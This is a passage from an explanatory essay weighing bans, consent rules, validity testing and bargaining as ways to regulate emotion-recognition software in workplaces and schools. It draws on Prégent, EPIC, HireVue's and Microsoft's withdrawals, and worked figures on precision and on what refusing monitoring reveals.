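| | Sensitivity and specificity of 80% | Sensitivity and specificity of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed workers flagged | 80 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Other workers flagged | 180 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Precision | 31% | 92% |

With the first system, most flagged workers who say they are fine are telling the truth, so a sensible manager would believe them. The second system nearly eliminates false alarms, but it exposes more of the distressed workers and gives their manager good reason to disbelieve them when they say they are fine.

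People already read one another's faces at work, but Prégent argues that software is different. She distinguishes control over who can read one's feelings in a particular situation from the ability to keep that control over time. A colleague who notices someone crying takes away that control for a moment. A system that reads the person in every meeting takes away the ability to keep it, which in her view makes the loss wrongful. People also can't see a colleague's heart rate, and they can ask whether they have misunderstood.

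One objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other technologies that reveal private information. Prégent replies that an apology judged by how much guilt software detects would no longer serve the same purpose, because people often commit themselves to forgiving or being patient before they fully feel it. Her argument depends on people trusting the software over the person in front of them. That seems likely when a manager reads a dashboard and less likely between friends, so her argument supports restrictions at work and school better than it supports a ban on private use. She accepts that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings.

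She also writes that current rules offer no principled reason to limit systems that work. That claim is too strong when applied to the EU's ban, because lawmakers cited the imbalance of power as well as the weak science.

EPIC is more concerned with what employers could do with the readings. Some products score how likely workers are to be dissatisfied, and an employer could use such a score as a pretext for dismissing people who are organising a union. For schools, EPIC cites a survey in which 58% of students said monitoring made them hold back their honest thoughts. The survey was about school monitoring generally, so it doesn't show how much emotion recognition would add to this effect.

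### The case against a ban

Researchers in affective computing have long argued that machines work better if they take feelings into account. Prégent quotes Rosalind Picard's 1997 warning that computers which ignore emotion "cannot sense what is important to people". One example is a tutoring program that carries on while a pupil gives up.

Employers and vendors also point out that **human judges make mistakes**. When AI Now called for a ban, the interview company HireVue replied that its technology had helped many candidates by removing "very significant human bias", according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*. Some HireVue customers interview thousands of people a day, and Kevin Parker, then the company's chief executive, said that human interviewers could not assess them all consistently, according to *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* from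 SHRM, a professional body for personnel managers.

That is a good argument for asking every applicant the same questions and scoring the answers by the same rules, but an employer can do both without analysing faces. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told SHRM that going back to manual screening "would be ludicrous", and in the same article she welcomed the end of HireVue's facial analysis. Biased software can also do wider damage than a biased manager, because someone with facial palsy could get the same low score from every company that uses it.

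A ban could also block useful applications. Katirai lists games that help autistic children practise recognising emotions, and monitoring meant to keep truck drivers safe. Prégent adds helping doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease or depression. In schools, a broad ban could rule out tutoring software that responds to a student's confusion without reporting it to anyone.

EPIC replies that safety doesn't require emotion recognition. Governments can limit driving hours and require breaks, and existing sensors can detect swerving or changes in steering. This argument is convincing for drowsy drivers but less so against a medical exception, because these alternatives don't help an autistic child understand a classmate's face. Aids for that purpose also need testing. In an early trial of a mirror designed to teach children about emotions, health professionals worried that it covered too few emotions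 and might make children uncomfortable.

A ban would be a loss for tutoring, but the size of that loss is uncertain because experiments so far haven't shown that detecting emotions adds anything to well-timed encouragement. A law could reduce the loss by allowing controlled trials, as the EDPB and EDPS proposed for research.

The third objection is that testing standards could separate sound tools from bad ones. Katirai found that the ethical guidelines proposed by researchers concentrate on a defined scope, ethical decision-making, fairness and privacy. These aims are sensible, but they don't specify what error rate a school should accept. A useful standard would require developers to test tools during ordinary lessons or shifts on people whose data wasn't used to build them, compare the results with what those people say they feel, and report error rates separately for each group.

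Critics reply that no test can be conclusive because nobody can observe a feeling directly. Prégent notes that other kinds of AI have a related problem. For example, software that predicts reoffending can't be checked on people who are kept in prison. It can be checked on those who are released, whereas an emotion detector's results can't be checked with certainty for anyone. Still, doctors test painkillers by asking patients how much pain they feel, so testing without a certain answer is harder but not pointless.

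An audit can also cover less than its buyers assume. In 2021 HireVue published one by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, which found that the company's claims about fairness and bias held up. The auditors examined one typical use, hiring people early in their careers, and HireVue had already dropped facial analysis by then. Even a perfect audit would not address Prégent's objection, because certifying that a system is accurate doesn't give workers a way to refuse it.

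### What HireVue and Microsoft gave up

In 2019, EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, calling HireVue's tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, when no American law specifically banned the practice.

HireVue told SHRM that its analysis of language had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports the company's figures that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker said this contribution wasn't worth the concern that using the data caused.

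HireVue had a reason to play down a feature it had just dropped, and Kahn doesn't explain how the company calculated the percentages. But HireVue had data from many real hiring decisions and had previously sold the feature, so its figures should worry anyone buying a similar product. The figures measure how well the feature's data predicted job performance, so they don't show whether the software recognised emotions. Dropping the feature affected fewer applicants than HireVue's size suggests, because only about 20% of its customers used automated scoring at the time. HireVue continued to analyse pauses and tone of voice, which it described as small factors.

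Microsoft closed emotion recognition in Face, its cloud service for analysing faces, to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives reasons that match both arguments for restriction. The company said that there was no agreed definition of emotion and that it was difficult to generalise from expressions to feelings across regions and groups. It also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use the results to discriminate or deny people services. It retired the detection of age, gender and smiles at the same time, but kept these capabilities for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

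In the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay, who studies the industry, notes that the withdrawal covered only the Face service. He wonders whether it was an easy win, since the product didn't work and was damaging Microsoft's reputation. The company had also patented a system for scoring meetings and worked on a tool that showed speakers the most expressive members of an online audience. McStay wanted Microsoft to stop processing data about emotions altogether.

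Other companies still sell what these two gave up. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* describes a journalist who ran MorphCast during a meeting with her boss. The software rated her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". Kopernica, launched in 2025, tracks more than 790 points on the body and can be plugged into other AI systems. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats.

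Nobody has a reliable count of how many employers use emotion recognition. EPIC writes that more than half of large American employers had adopted it by 2023. But The Irish Times cites a Gartner estimate that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor staff in any way, including by logging keystrokes or tracking location. If both figures were right, about three in four of the companies that monitor staff would be using emotion recognition, which seems too high.

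### Consent when refusal is costly

HireVue supports the Illinois law that requires applicants' consent to AI analysis of their interviews. Consent rules suit vendors because most applicants will probably agree if refusing means losing the chance of a job.

EPIC argues that consent is almost impossible to obtain properly in schools. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, but pupils often can't withdraw it or move to another school. A parent's signature solves only part of the problem, because if one family refuses and the camera covers the whole room, the school has to mask that child's image, move the child or switch the system off.

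Refusing monitoring can also reveal what the worker wanted to hide. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, 100 of whom are distressed, if half of the distressed workers refuse but only 5% of the others do, there will be 50 distressed refusers and 45 others. An employer who knows nothing else can then infer that someone who refuses is 53% likely to be distressed, compared with 10% for the workforce as a whole. Refusal reveals more as more of the other workers agree to monitoring. If only 1% of them refuse, the figure rises to 85%.

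Consent protects people only if they lose nothing by refusing and the employer can't find out who refused. A stress app whose results only the worker can see could meet both conditions. An employer that uses recorded job interviews would have to offer an equally good alternative without telling the recruiter who had chosen it.

### What each rule would catch

The table applies six possible rules to three products. The first product scores job applicants' faces inaccurately, the second sends a manager accurate stress scores for each worker, and the third is a tutoring program that responds to a pupil's confusion but doesn't report it to anyone.

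| Rule | Inaccurate hiring software | Accurate stress scores | Private tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Ban at work and in education | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal in school, legal at home |
| Consent | Legal if applicants agree | Legal if workers agree | Legal if the pupil or parent agrees |
| Proof of validity before sale | Illegal | Legal | Legal if it passes |
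| Group-level reports only | Illegal | Legal only as averages | Legal |
| Bargaining | Probably legal, as applicants have no seat at the table | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the parents |

A full ban is the simplest option to state, but it would affect much more than schools and offices. At an OpenAI event in May 2024, a researcher asked ChatGPT to judge his mood from his face, and it described him as "happy and cheerful with a big smile". A ban applied literally would forbid that, and would also stop a blind person from using similar software at a family party.

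Banning these systems in particular settings, such as schools and workplaces, addresses both arguments where people find it hardest to refuse. But such a ban would cover tutoring software that helps a pupil as well as a dashboard that ranks her. Lawmakers could exempt systems that give their results only to the person whose emotions they assess, although a school could still make pupils use them.

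Requiring vendors to prove that their products are valid would remove the worst ones and let good ones through. The EDPB and EDPS wanted outside experts, not just the developer, to check high-risk AI before it goes on sale. But a vendor might pass by claiming that its product does less. EPIC reports that Retorio, the company whose software Airtame used to rank applicants, says its coaching product falls outside the EU's AI Act because it is merely "checking facial expressions". A product that only claims to count smiles could easily pass an accuracy test. Proof of validity would work better as a condition for using an exception to a ban than as a replacement for the ban.

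Reporting only group results limits the software to comparing lessons or teams, where it is most reliable. The groups have to be large enough to hide individual scores, and the Italian regulator doubted that Myndoor's were. The cameras or wristbands also stay in place, so a future manager could switch individual scores back on.

Bargaining lets the people affected set conditions that a general law would miss, such as a ban on using emotion readings to discipline people or an end date for a trial. AI Now recommended that workers have the right to contest these systems and agree standards collectively, with the help of unions. Pressure from staff can also work without a formal agreement. The Irish Times reports that Meta said it had scaled back a plan to collect employees' mouse movements and keystrokes after staff complained in 2026. But most call-centre agents are easier to replace than Meta's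 engineers, so they probably have less leverage. In schools, parents may want a weekly attention score that their child would refuse.
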